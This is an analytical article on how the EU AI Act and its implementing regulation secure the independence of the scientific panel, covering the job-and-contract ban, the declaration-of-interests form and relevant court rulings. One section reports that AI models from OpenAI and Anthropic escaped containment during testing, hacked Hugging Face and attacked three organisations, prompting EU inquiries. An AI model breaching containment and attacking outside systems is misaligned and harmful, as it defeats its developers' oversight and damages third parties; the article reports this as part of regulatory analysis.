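# Independence of the EU AI Act's scientific panel when frontier AI expertise sits in industry

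## What the scientific panel does and why its independence matters

The scientific panel is a group of 60 experts who advise the European Commission on enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It mainly advises on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The Commission announced the members' appointment on 1 June 2026 in a press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, and they serve for two years. The Act requires them to be independent of any provider, meaning anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. However, much of the expertise this work requires is held by people who work for providers or depend on their money.

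### The rules the panel helps to enforce

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives every such provider four duties. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first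 two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Under the Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. It could seriously affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread through products that contain the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

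*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The provider runs the tests, writes up the results and initially decides which incidents to report, so an official judging whether the testing was good enough starts from the company's own account.

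The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems. The AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

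Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum sets the ceiling only for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. The 7% ceiling given in some press reports does not apply to these providers. A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives incorrect or incomplete answers to a request for information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or withholds access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

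The AI Office used its new powers within a month. On 29 August 2026 it sent formal requests for information to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The same day, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

### The panel's tasks

Article 68 of the Act creates the panel, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 68* gives its tasks. The experts advise and support the AI Office, in particular by:

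- alerting it to possible systemic risks at EU level from general-purpose models;
- helping to develop tools and methods, including benchmarks, for evaluating what models can do;
- advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and on how to classify other general-purpose models and systems;
- helping to develop other tools and templates;
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products in each member state, when these ask for help or work across borders;
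- supporting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, through which the Commission settles disagreements over a national authority's measure against an AI system.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint one member as rapporteur to lead each task and two others as contributors. A panel of 60 can therefore do much of its work in groups of three, so one member's ties to a company can matter more than the panel's size suggests. The Commission pays the rapporteur and contributors when the AI Office has requested the task. Members may also start work on their own initiative, including work on an alert.

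### Alerts, information requests and evaluations

Besides giving advice, the panel has three levers that bear directly on a provider.

A qualified alert is a formal warning to the AI Office. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition, the panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It may also send one when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, for instance because the provider has not declared how much computing power went into it. A majority of the members must support the alert, which must give the provider's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to deal with it. If the office first asks for more information, the two weeks start when it has the answer. It then either closes the alert or opens measures against the provider,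 which range from information requests and evaluations to demands for corrective action. *Recital 163*, in the same edition, states that alerts should "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the implementing regulation leaves the AI Office free to decide that no follow-up is due.

According to the same recital, the panel has a route to company documents because its experts need information to do their tasks. They cannot demand it themselves. A rapporteur, backed by a third of the members, asks the AI Office to have the Commission request it from the provider. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the task and that the request is limited to what the task needs. The AI Office has two weeks to weigh this against the protection of trade secrets and decide, and it must give reasons if it refuses. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the documents, for a limited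 time, and only after the rapporteur has declared what the documents are for and described how the group will keep them confidential.

Evaluation is the most intrusive of these powers. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office may test a model itself when the documents do not settle whether the provider has complied, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do the testing. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (the interface by which software sends queries to a model) or other technical means. A panel member in this role would produce test results that can be compared with the company's own.

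Before the Commission had chosen any members, Kai Zenner (2025) called the panel one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, was writing in a personal capacity. His description fits the panel's place in the process better than its formal powers. The members cannot fine anyone, and the AI Office can turn down their requests and close their alerts. They contribute technical judgement, which carries weight only as far as officials, companies and courts accept it as honest.

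### From the Act to the first meetings

The EU's legislators adopted the Act in June 2024, and the Commission followed with the implementing regulation on 7 March 2025. Experts could apply from 16 June to 14 September 2025. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) described the job as advising and supporting the AI Office and national authorities, particularly on enforcement. The Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on model providers began to apply and two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers were due to start.

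According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the monitorability of models (how far people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel met again in Brussels on 23 November. Members met in person for the first time, with some taking part online. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, set out where it needed scientific input and invited members to propose topics. The experts then worked out the scope of their first projects, which cover evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

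### The first case

The October meeting followed a run of incidents in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes both. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, convened the panel and spoke to it about losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

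After that meeting, and four months after its members were appointed, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the two companies about every instance in which their models had breached containment, whether the breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices.

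Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and the answer is uncertain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that the rules do not apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official whom Punto Informatico quotes said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 lends this some support, because the risks a provider must assess include those that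 stem from a model's development.

In December 2026 Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If proceedings follow, the panel's questions will have helped gather evidence in a case that could end in a fine.

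An expert with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic might review that company's replies too leniently. One with a stake in a competitor might press the company too hard, or learn something commercially useful from the replies if the expert's group received them. Even if an expert did none of these things, the stake would give the companies' lawyers a chance to challenge the outcome and the public a reason to doubt it.

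Yet the people best able to judge the replies often have such ties. To tell whether a company has listed every breach, or whether its new safeguards would have stopped the last one, an expert needs to know how developers train, contain and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A panel without that expertise cannot check the companies' claims, but if the panel draws its expertise from the companies, others may not trust its checks even if it is able to make them. The Commission cannot avoid this problem by hiring evaluators from outside the panel, because Article 92 requires them to meet the same conditions of expertise and independence.

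## Which ties to an AI company bar an expert

Article 68(2)(b) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires experts to "be able to demonstrate" their "independence from any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The expert therefore bears the burden of proof. The condition covers every provider, not only the company whose model the panel is examining, so someone who works for a maker of AI recruitment software cannot join, although the panel mainly deals with general-purpose models. The Act does not define independence. A job at a provider clearly rules it out, but the Act leaves open whether shares, a research grant or a job the expert left last year do so as well.

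Article 68(4) requires sitting panel members to work impartially and objectively, and bars them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, including their employers, their governments and the Commission. It also requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", so the legislators evidently expected some members to have interests that needed managing.

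The Commission turned the condition into a test in Article 10 of its implementing regulation. Under Article 10(1), experts serve in a personal capacity, so a professor on the panel gives her own opinion rather than her university's, and they may not delegate their work. Under Article 10(2), independence from providers requires that an expert be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during the term of office, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

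### The qualifier and the call

That last clause is ambiguous. If it qualifies only the contractual relationship, every employee of a provider is barred, but an expert with a contract is barred only when the contract could compromise their independence. If it also qualifies employment, the Commission could accept an employee whose job it considers harmless. The first reading follows the word order more closely.

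Without the clause, the ban would cover trivial contracts. Anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider, and so does a researcher who accepts a company's terms of service to run experiments on its model. It would be hard to find an expert in evaluating these models who had never entered into such a contract. The clause keeps these people eligible, but a consultant could also use it to argue that a modest fee for a day's workshop could not have affected her judgement.

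Former employees of a provider are a harder case. Their confidentiality agreements commonly outlast the job, and they may also have promised not to criticise the company. Either is a contract with a provider that may still be in force during the expert's term, so the Commission would have to decide whether it could affect the expert's independence. A promise not to criticise clearly could, because the panel may have to send a formal warning about that company's model. A duty to protect trade secrets is less troubling, though it could stop a member from telling colleagues something they need to know.

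The European Commission's call for experts omits the qualifier in the final clause of Article 10(2). It says a candidate may not be an employee of a provider or "in a contractual relationship with" one, either "at the time of expressing interest" or during the term. Taken literally, this excludes chatbot subscribers and every former employee whose confidentiality agreement is still in force. The Commission's June 2025 announcement of the call was just as strict, telling experts to "remain independent of any AI provider". *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, Stieffatre's news report for Agence Europe, also quoted Article 10(2) without its final clause. A journalist or company lawyer who relies on these texts will hold members to a stricter standard than the regulation does.

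The difference between the call and the regulation matters most after appointment. Article 3(1) of the regulation lets the Commission set selection criteria in the call, so the call's stricter wording could decide who got onto the panel. However, the power to dismiss a member in Article 4(2) refers back to Article 10. A member who signs a harmless contract with a provider in 2027 would therefore break the call's rule but not the regulation's.

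The call also applied the ban earlier, from the date of application. Under the regulation alone, a company employee could have applied in the summer of 2025 and resigned just before the appointments on 1 June 2026. The call required candidates to have no such job or contract when they applied, and applications closed on 14 September 2025. Its wording does not cover the eight and a half months between that deadline and the appointments, but experts had to update their declarations of interests before taking office.

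### How the Commission narrowed its draft

The Commission had first proposed a much broader ban. It published its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) on 18 October 2024 and held a consultation until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation* (2024). ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes the two passages that mattered most. Draft Article 10(2) said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider, and draft Article 3(3) listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria.

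Neither phrase appears in the final text, where Article 10(2) refers only to jobs and contracts and Article 3(3) requires independence from providers, impartiality and objectivity. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news report, described the change as a move from a blanket prohibition on any potential interest to a focused requirement of independence from model providers. That description is right about the kinds of tie but too narrow about the companies, because Article 10(2) still covers providers of AI systems as well as of general-purpose models.

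LexisNexis also pointed out that the final text does not expressly treat work for right holders or think tanks as a problem. Right holders are copyright owners such as publishers and record labels, and some of them are in dispute with AI companies over training data. An expert employed by a publisher may therefore pass the test despite having a stake in how the AI Office treats those companies. An expert at a think tank that depends on a provider's donations may also pass.

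The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the rule to be stricter. It had sent the Commission a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a month before the draft appeared. The letter argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission could not manage the resulting conflicts. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and "must be eliminated". It also cited *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company successfully challenged a decision because the expert body involved was not objectively impartial. ICCL expected AI companies to bring similar challenges.

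That argument is stronger on the legal risk than on the supply of experts. The letter assured the Commission that it would easily fill the panel because public money funds the best academics. But it also cited Jonathan Kanter, then the US official in charge of competition law, who had said that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare. If Kanter was right, a ban on every conflict would exclude many of the academics ICCL was counting on. As a fallback, ICCL proposed moving conflicted experts to the advisory forum, the separate body through which industry, civil society and academia advise the Commission.

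In its comments on the draft, ICCL asked for a clause making experts ineligible if their declaration of interests showed a conflict. It also pointed out that, under one recital, the chair and secretariat would consider "possible conflicts of interests" when choosing members for a task, which was inconsistent with the Commission selecting only people without conflicts. The Commission resolved the inconsistency by keeping the reference to possible conflicts and dropping the requirement that there be none, the opposite of what ICCL wanted.

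The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, did not ask for any change to the ban. It asked the Commission, in its *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), to publish all declarations of interests within two weeks. The final text provides for publication "without undue delay". Two professional bodies, the European actuaries' association AAE (2024) and the computing society ACM, did not discuss conflicts of interest in their responses. ACM did warn in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) that the skills the panel needed might exist only in certain regions, and that the limit of three experts per member state should take account of this.

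The App Association, a trade association of small software developers, asked the Commission in its *Feedback of ACT* (2024) to make clear that the panel would include representatives from various levels of industry, in particular small and medium-sized firms, because these face compliance problems that larger companies do not. Many such firms sell products that contain AI, which makes them providers, so seating their staff would have contradicted Article 68(2)(b). The final regulation does not reserve places for industry.

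None of these submissions asked the Commission to narrow the ban to jobs and contracts, and the recitals of the final regulation do not explain the change. The motive may have been practical, because "other interests" could have covered almost any contact with a company, including an invitation to speak or free access to a model, and the Commission had up to 60 places to fill.

### Where the ban reaches too far

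Article 10(2) uses the Act's definition of a provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu prints alongside Article 68. The definition covers companies, public authorities and any other body that puts an AI system into service under its own name, whatever its size and whether or not users pay.

A university that builds a chatbot to answer students' questions and runs it under its own name is a provider under this definition. So is a hospital with its own diagnostic tool, or a ministry that commissions software to sort applications and puts its name on it. All their staff are therefore employees of a provider, and the call, taken literally, excludes them. Article 10(2) may exclude them too, unless its qualifier applies to employment as well as to contracts.

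The Act's research exemption solves only part of this problem. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university therefore does not become a provider when its laboratory trains a model to study how models learn. The exemption does not cover the student chatbot, because answering questions about enrolment is not research. It also does not clearly protect a laboratory that releases its model for anyone to use, because the model then no longer serves research alone.

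Individuals can be providers too. A researcher who publishes an AI tool under her own name may become one, and requiring her to be independent of the provider then makes little sense. An organisation that tests frontier models may also be a provider if it builds an automated testing system and offers it to others, even though the panel needs people with that kind of experience.

The Commission cannot have applied the definition literally. The Commission says most of the members work in academia, and it is hard to believe that none of their universities runs its own AI system outside research. The sensible reading is that the ban concerns employers whose interests AI supervision could affect in a way that might sway the expert. The qualifier in Article 10(2) reflects this idea, and the Commission would have done better to repeat it in the call and make clear that it applies to employees.

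### Ties the ban leaves out

The definition of a provider is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers only companies that have released a product or put a system into service in the EU. A start-up that is training a frontier model but has released nothing in Europe is probably not yet a provider, so its employees could pass the test. The same is true of a developer that sells only in the United States or China.

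Most of the gaps, however, concern the kind of tie. The table applies the wording of the draft, the regulation and the call to some common cases. "No" means only that the ban does not by itself exclude the expert. The expert may still have to declare the tie, and the Commission may still refuse to appoint them or restrict what they do.

| Tie | Draft of October 2024 | Implementing regulation | Call |
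|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consultancy contract with a provider | Yes | If it could affect independence | Yes |
| Shares in a provider, bought on the stock exchange | Yes | No | No |
| Provider's grant to the expert's university | Unclear | No | No |
| Provider's contract with the expert's employer | Unclear | No | No |
| Job at a provider that ended the day before the application | No, unless an interest remains | No | No |

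Share ownership is the clearest example of a tie that the draft covered and the final text does not. An expert could own a large stake in a frontier company without being its employee or having a contract with it. Whether the expert is barred may even depend on how they acquired the stake. Someone who bought shares on a stock exchange has no contract with the company, whereas a former employee with stock options usually does, even if the options are worth less.

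Under Article 10(1), experts serve in a personal capacity, which helps to explain why the ban in Article 10(2) covers their own jobs and contracts but not money paid to their employers. If a frontier company pays a testing organisation to examine its models, its contract is with the organisation and not the researchers, even if the fees cover their salaries. The same applies to a grant to a university department, or to free or early access to a model under an agreement that the institution signs. Some organisations that test frontier models depend on this kind of support, or on foundations whose wealth includes shares in AI companies. The foundations are not providers, so the ban does not apply to their grants either.

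There is no cooling-off period before the term, so an employee could have left a frontier company on 13 September 2025 and applied the next day. Experts on the reserve list, whom the Commission can appoint to replace members who leave, also had to be free of such ties when they applied, but the ban doesn't cover them until their term starts. One of them could work for a provider throughout 2026, resign and join the panel in 2027.

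There is no waiting period after the term either. A member may take a job with a provider the day after leaving the panel, even if she has read that company's documents. Professional secrecy still binds her, because the regulation applies Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to members, and that duty continues after they leave. But secrecy does not address the influence of a future job. A member who hopes to work for a company in 2028 has a reason to avoid annoying it in 2027, and Article 10(2) does not apply until she signs a contract.

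People who recently left a frontier company know how it trains and tests its models today, but this knowledge dates quickly. A two-year cooling-off period before joining the panel would exclude them while their knowledge is most useful. A cooling-off period after the term would deprive the panel of less knowledge, but it could discourage applicants who serve part-time and must earn most of their living elsewhere. These drawbacks could justify a short period, or one limited to companies whose models the member has examined, but the regulation has neither.

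Some of these ties may still be incompatible with the Act, because Article 68(2)(b) requires independence and an implementing regulation cannot relax a condition that the legislators set. The ban on jobs and contracts is therefore best read as a minimum. A court could find that an expert with most of her savings in one AI company is not independent of it, even if she complies with Article 10(2). The Commission has to make the same judgement when it examines the expert's declaration of interests, but the regulation sets no threshold.

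### What happens if a member breaks the rule

Under Article 4(2) of the regulation, the Commission "may dismiss" an expert who no longer fulfils the conditions of Article 10. Under Article 10(5), the AI Office "may take all appropriate measures", including dismissal, when an expert breaches the rules on personal capacity, independence or the declaration of interests. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the same institution decides in either case. After a dismissal, the Commission appoints a replacement from the reserve list or, if necessary, through a new call.

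Dismissal is optional in both articles, so the regulation would not oblige the Commission to remove a member who took a job with OpenAI. The call goes further, stating that members who no longer meet the independence requirements "may be dismissed" and "shall no longer be invited" to meetings or activities. On that wording, the Commission can choose whether to end the membership, but it cannot let the member keep working on the panel. It is uncertain whether a member could enforce the regulation's softer wording against the call.

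Some discretion is useful while the definition of a provider is so broad. If dismissal were automatic, a member could be removed because their university launched a chatbot. But the AI Office makes the decision and relies on the panel's help, so it would lose scarce expertise each time it enforced the rule strictly. Neither article gives an outsider the right to demand a dismissal, requires the Commission to publish its reasons for keeping a member, or provides for a review of the work the member did while in breach.

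## The declaration of interests and how a conflict is judged

An expert can comply with the ban on jobs and contracts and still have other ties to AI companies. The Commission learns about these ties mainly from the declaration of interests. Article 10(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires experts to declare any interest that could compromise their independence, impartiality or objectivity, or that others could reasonably think does so. This covers shares, research grants and an employer's income, most of which fall outside the ban. Experts must also declare the relevant circumstances of close relatives.

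Experts had to send the declaration with their application, using a form in Annex I to the call. The European Commission warned that it would reject anyone who answered "yes" to a question without giving details. Annex I also defines a conflict of interest, for the purposes of the call, as an interest that may compromise, or may reasonably be perceived as compromising, someone's ability to act independently and in the public interest when advising on the panel's subject. Officials can therefore find a conflict if a reasonable outsider might think an expert would favour a company, even if they do not conclude this themselves.

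Much of the wording comes from the European Commission's standard form for its expert groups, the committees that advise it in many fields. The guidance in Annex II to the call refers at one point to "the expert group or sub-group in question", although it concerns only the panel. The Commission revised its general rules for these groups in 2016, partly to manage conflicts better among experts who serve in a personal capacity. The form has no questions about ties peculiar to AI, such as early access to unreleased models or a promise not to criticise a former employer, so applicants must work out for themselves where these belong.

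### The eight headings

Most of the questions concern organisations "with an interest in the field of activity" of the panel, which the list below calls interested organisations. Applicants must declare:

1. jobs, consultancy work, unpaid posts and legal representation for an interested organisation in the past five years;
2. a part in such an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on the output of its scientific advisory body, in the past five years;
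3. support that they or their research entity received from an interested organisation in the past five years, including grants, rents, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support;
4. current investments of more than EUR 10,000 in any one interested company, or carrying at least 5% of its votes;
5. patents, trade marks, copyrights and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
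6. expert opinions or testimony they gave for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process in the past five years, and any post in which they represented interests or defended an opinion in the panel's field;
7. interests of close family members that others could see as undermining the expert's independence;
8. anything else that others could see in that way.

Suppose a professor who designs tests for AI models applied to join the panel in August 2025. She advised a frontier company for a fee until 2022, so she lists the consultancy under employment. The same company gave her laboratory a grant in 2023, which she lists under research support even though the university signed the contract. She also holds a patent on a method for watermarking AI-generated text or images so that software can recognise them. A recommendation from the panel could make the patent more valuable,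 so she lists it under intellectual property. In 2024 she testified to a parliamentary committee for a consumer group that wanted stricter rules. She lists this under public positions, because the duty to declare applies to campaigners' interests as well as companies'.

For an application in August 2025, the five-year period began in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Few jobs relevant to today's frontier models fall outside it. Someone who left a company in 2019 does not have to list the job but must list any shares she still holds if they exceed the investment threshold.

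The form covers several ties that the ban omits. A foundation's grant counts as research support, even if the foundation has no AI products, because the question also covers non-profit organisations with an interest in the field. An expert who works for a publisher in dispute with AI companies must declare the job.

The question about employment has a gap, however. It covers paid work only for a "legal entity", which the form defines as a business or other organisation with significant commercial funding, but it covers unpaid posts in both legal entities and a "body", meaning a governmental, international or non-profit organisation. Read literally, it requires an unpaid adviser to a non-profit to declare the post, but not a salaried employee of the same non-profit. Some organisations that test frontier models are non-profits. The omission would rarely hide anything, because the Commission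 also publishes members' CVs, but a careful applicant would declare the job anyway.

The definition of family is narrow too. It covers the expert's spouse or registered partner, parents and children, and the spouse's children, but not siblings or unregistered partners. If the professor has an unregistered partner who runs a research team at a frontier company, she would have to disclose this under the last heading, and only if she accepts that others could see it as undermining her independence.

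### The investment threshold

If the professor also owns EUR 9,000 of shares in each of three listed companies that provide AI models, she has EUR 27,000 invested in total. She still leaves the investment heading blank, because no single holding exceeds EUR 10,000 or comes near 5% of a company's votes. An applicant with EUR 10,500 in one of the companies and no other shares must fill it in, although that is less than half the professor's total.

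A threshold for each company makes sense if the main worry is that an expert will favour one company over another. But much of the panel's advice affects many companies at once. If the panel recommends stricter evaluations for all systemic-risk models, all three of the professor's holdings could lose value.

She may still have to declare the shares under the last heading, because EUR 27,000 could make others doubt her independence. Article 10(3) of the regulation supports this, since it covers any such interest and sets no minimum amount. The better reading is therefore that the threshold determines when an investment always needs an entry, and that smaller holdings need one when they add up to something significant. The guidance is not explicit about this, though, and an applicant could honestly conclude that shares below the threshold need not be declared.

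A holding can also cross the threshold during the term. If one of the professor's EUR 9,000 holdings rises by 12%, it is worth EUR 10,080 and she should update her form. Shares in a private company have no daily price, so a former employee may learn that she has crossed the threshold only when new investors buy in. The form does not mention investment funds, although many savers own shares in large AI companies through them. If the professor's husband also owns EUR 9,000 of shares in the same company, the couple has EUR 18,000 in it, but neither holding alone exceeds the threshold. The family heading has no threshold, so she would have to judge whether to declare his shares.

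### From the form to a decision

The AI Office, which runs the selection, checks applications against public information such as publications, partly to look for conflicts. Scientific papers often list their funders and the authors' employers, so these checks should reveal many undeclared grants and jobs. They are much less likely to reveal shares in a private company or a spouse's savings. For those, the Commission mostly relies on the expert's declaration "on my honour" that the form is true and complete.

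Annex II states that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict and that a "yes" on the form does not automatically disqualify anyone. Officials review the answers and decide whether a conflict exists. If they find none, the expert is eligible for appointment without restrictions. If they find one, they must either refuse the appointment or restrict what the expert may do. They may exclude a member from certain meetings, from work such as drafting opinions, or from the discussion and vote on particular items. When they refuse, they must tell the applicant the result of the assessment.

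If officials find a conflict, they must either appoint the expert with restrictions or refuse the appointment. Most of their discretion therefore lies in deciding whether an interest amounts to a conflict, and Annex II gives no further criteria for that decision. It also gives no criteria for choosing between restrictions and refusal, except that the choice depends on "the specific circumstances".

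The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, has a more detailed system. The Court of Justice of the EU's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024) describes the 2016 version. The agency sorted experts by whether they had direct interests, such as consultancy for a drug company, indirect interests, such as leading a company-sponsored trial, or none. A table set out the restrictions for each kind of interest, depending on when the expert had it and what role she would play. A drug company could therefore largely predict the restrictions from an expert's declaration, which nobody can do for the AI panel. A table would be harder to draw up for AI because there is less agreement on how much ties such as free model access matter, but the Commission could at least have explained how it treats the most common ones.

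The case also suggests how the EU's courts might review a decision to appoint someone with a conflict. D & A Pharma, a French company, had applied to sell a drug for alcohol dependence. The agency consulted a group of experts, one of whom was leading a company-sponsored trial of another drug for the same condition. D & A Pharma lost in the General Court, the lower court, partly because it could not point to any biased statement by the experts.

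The Court of Justice disagreed. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles companies to impartial treatment, so an EU body must rule out any legitimate doubt about bias, whatever the expert actually did. One expert with a conflict can taint the procedure even if that expert does not lead the group and the group reaches its opinion collectively. Because the group deliberates in confidence, an outsider could not prove the expert's influence. The agency may balance impartiality against the need for good advice, but it may not adopt weak restrictions just to have more experts available. The judges also held that an expert who leads a sponsored trial of a rival drug cannot qualify for the group just by staying away from the final deliberations and vote.

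The Court set aside the lower court's ruling on impartiality, but it annulled the Commission's refusal of the drug because the agency should have consulted its standing group of psychiatry experts instead of setting up a new one. ICCL is therefore only partly right to cite the judgment as a successful challenge over impartiality.

The Charter also binds the Commission, so AI companies could make the same argument against a decision that relies on the panel. A member with a grant from Anthropic who works on OpenAI's replies is in a similar position to the expert with the rival drug. Barring her only from Anthropic's files might therefore not be enough. A court could still distinguish the cases, because the agency's expert group gave an opinion on one drug, whereas much of the panel's advice concerns general methods. A qualified alert about a named model is much closer to the drug opinion.

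### Seven experts, one form

The table shows how the ban and the form apply to seven typical experts. "Discretion" means that the expert must declare the tie, and officials decide whether to appoint her, restrict her work or refuse her.

| Expert | Ban on jobs and contracts | Heading on the form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company | Excludes her | Employment | Refusal: the call leaves no choice |
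| Left an AI company last month and kept shares | Depends on any contract still in force | Employment; investments if above the threshold | Discretion, unless a remaining contract excludes her |
| Professor with a company grant | Does not apply if only the university signed | Research support | Discretion |
| Tester whose employer a company pays | Does not apply if only the employer signed | Employment, research support or other information | Discretion |
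| Tester whose employer gets only free model access | Does not apply if only the employer signed | Research support | Discretion |
| Academic whose university runs its own AI system | Excludes her if officials read the call literally | Employment, if the university counts as a legal entity | Refusal on paper, discretion in practice |
| Researcher whose spouse works at an AI company | Does not apply | Family | Discretion |

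Only the company employee's outcome is certain. The person who left a company last month has the strongest ties of the experts officials could still appoint, because she recently worked there and has savings invested in it. Officials could refuse her, or they could appoint her for her recent knowledge and keep her away from work that affects the company. Annex II does not mention requiring an expert to sell shares. She could sell hers voluntarily and submit a new form, which would remove the investment but not the five-year entry for the job.

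The professor must declare support that went to the "research entity" she belongs to, but the form does not specify whether this means her laboratory, her department or the whole university. If it means the university, she must declare company grants to colleagues she has never met. If it means only the laboratory, she may leave out a large donation that pays for the building she works in. Two professors at the same university could honestly give different answers.

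The form covers the second tester's free model access more clearly than the fees paid to the first tester's employer, although free access is the smaller tie. Free access is "non-monetary support", so the second tester must declare it under research support. A fee for testing a model is payment for a service, and an applicant could argue that it is not support. If the testing organisation gets much of its income from such fees, it counts as a legal entity on the form, and the first tester must declare her job there. That entry would name her employer but not necessarily the companies that pay it. A careful tester would list those companies in the description or under the last heading, since a company that provides much of her employer's income could affect her salary.

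An organisation that relies on free access to a company's models for research may also hesitate to publish an unfavourable result, even if the company pays it nothing, because the company can withdraw the access. But testers cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so officials would exclude many experts with recent experience of testing frontier models if they treated every access agreement as a conflict. Ignoring these agreements altogether would miss the pressure they can create. The form covers which companies gave the support and for how long, but not whether the organisation was free to publish what it found.

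The Court of Justice has dealt with a problem like the sixth expert's. *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarises a case about two university hospital employees who had helped to assess a cancer drug made by Pharma Mar. Under the medicines agency's rules, a job at a drug company is in principle incompatible with working for the agency. The General Court had treated the hospital as a drug company because it controlled a cell therapy centre that met the definition. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that university hospitals devote themselves to care, teaching and research and do not market medicines, and that excluding all their staff could cause a shortage of experts in some fields.

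By analogy, a university's chatbot for students should not make its professors count as industry staff. The analogy is limited because the AI Act defines a provider broadly, which supports a literal reading more than the medicines rules did. Even so, the Court's concern about shortages of experts applies at least as strongly to AI, and it would help the Commission defend a professor's appointment.

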